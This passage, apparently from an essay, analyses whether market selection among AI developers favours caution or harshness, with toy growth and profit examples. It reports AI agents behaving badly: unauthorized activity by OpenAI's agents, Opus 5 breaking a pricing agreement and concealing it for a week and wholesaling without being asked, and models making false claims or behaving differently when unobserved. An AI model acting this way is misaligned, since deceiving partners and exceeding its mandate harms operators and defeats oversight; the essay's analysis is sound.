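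Some developers want to slow down together. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic unilaterally committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Coordinating on pace is harder, because each company gains if it keeps going while the others slow down. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

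An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI might be feasible, since sellers in the smallest experimental markets also learned to compete less aggressively. But open-weight developers four months behind them would have a strong incentive not to join.

### Ruin favors caution, and rivalry favors harshness

Two results about firms remain relevant even where selection works well, and they have opposite implications for AI developers.

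If accidents can close the AI developers that cause them, selection could eventually favor careful developers, in line with Dutta and Radner's finding that cautious firms outlast profit maximizers. Suppose ten careless AI companies grow by 25% a year, but each has a 3% chance every year of an accident that closes it. Ten careful companies start at the same size, grow by 20% a year, and never have such accidents. After a century, there is a 61% chance that no careless company is left.

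But selection in this example takes a century. After 20 years, about five of the careless companies are still open, each more than twice as large as a careful one, and together they have more than half of the business. The example also assumes that no other company suffers for a careless company's accident. If a government responded to one company's accident by closing the whole industry, careful companies would close too, and caution would bring no advantage. OpenAI has so far lost weeks of training to the incidents of 2026, which is far from enough to close it, although it has notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents.

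The result about relative profit is less reassuring, because a developer could gain an advantage by hurting its rivals more than itself. Suppose two developers would each earn 100 by testing their next models for three months. If one releases its model untested, it earns 80 and its rival earns 50. A company that cared only about its own profit would finish the tests. But if customers, investors and the best engineers go to whichever company is ahead, the company that skips the tests gains an advantage.

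In the Arena tests, the agents' goal was to beat one another rather than to earn as much as possible. A cartel raises the profits of all its members, so it doesn't by itself put an agent ahead of a partner of the same size, but an agent can get ahead by joining one and then undercutting the others. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, while both of Kimi's rivals undercut its prices. Opus 5 also started wholesaling without being asked, and offered other operators discounts if they followed its retail prices.

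Nobody has measured which of the two effects is stronger among AI developers. The effect of rivalry requires only a few companies that watch each other closely, which the industry already has. The effect of ruin requires accidents that are severe and expensive for the company responsible. This suggests rivalry will matter more at first, unless laws make developers pay for the harm they cause.

### Harm that doesn't need selection

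Among AI developers and systems, growth is fast, but persistence is poor, the environment is unstable, and nobody has shown that honest agents consistently earn less than dishonest ones. This undermines the claim that competition must lead to unconstrained goal pursuit. It doesn't make unconstrained goal pursuit unlikely, because processes other than selection can also produce it.

A developer could decide to sell an agent without limits because it expects customers to want one, just as traders at the large Texas generators worked out their bids without market selection. A developer could also create one by accident. El and Zou's models made more false claims after a single round of training, before any market could have chosen between them. Omohundro's argument about self-improving systems doesn't involve competition, and neither does one company's training mistake that ends up in every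 copy of a popular model.

Weak selection also removes a reason for optimism, because Domingos's prediction that disobedient systems will die out depends on Winter's conditions as much as Hendrycks's prediction does. If models change every few months and customers can't see how an agent behaves when nobody is checking, the market won't reliably eliminate the workshop's dishonest agent either.
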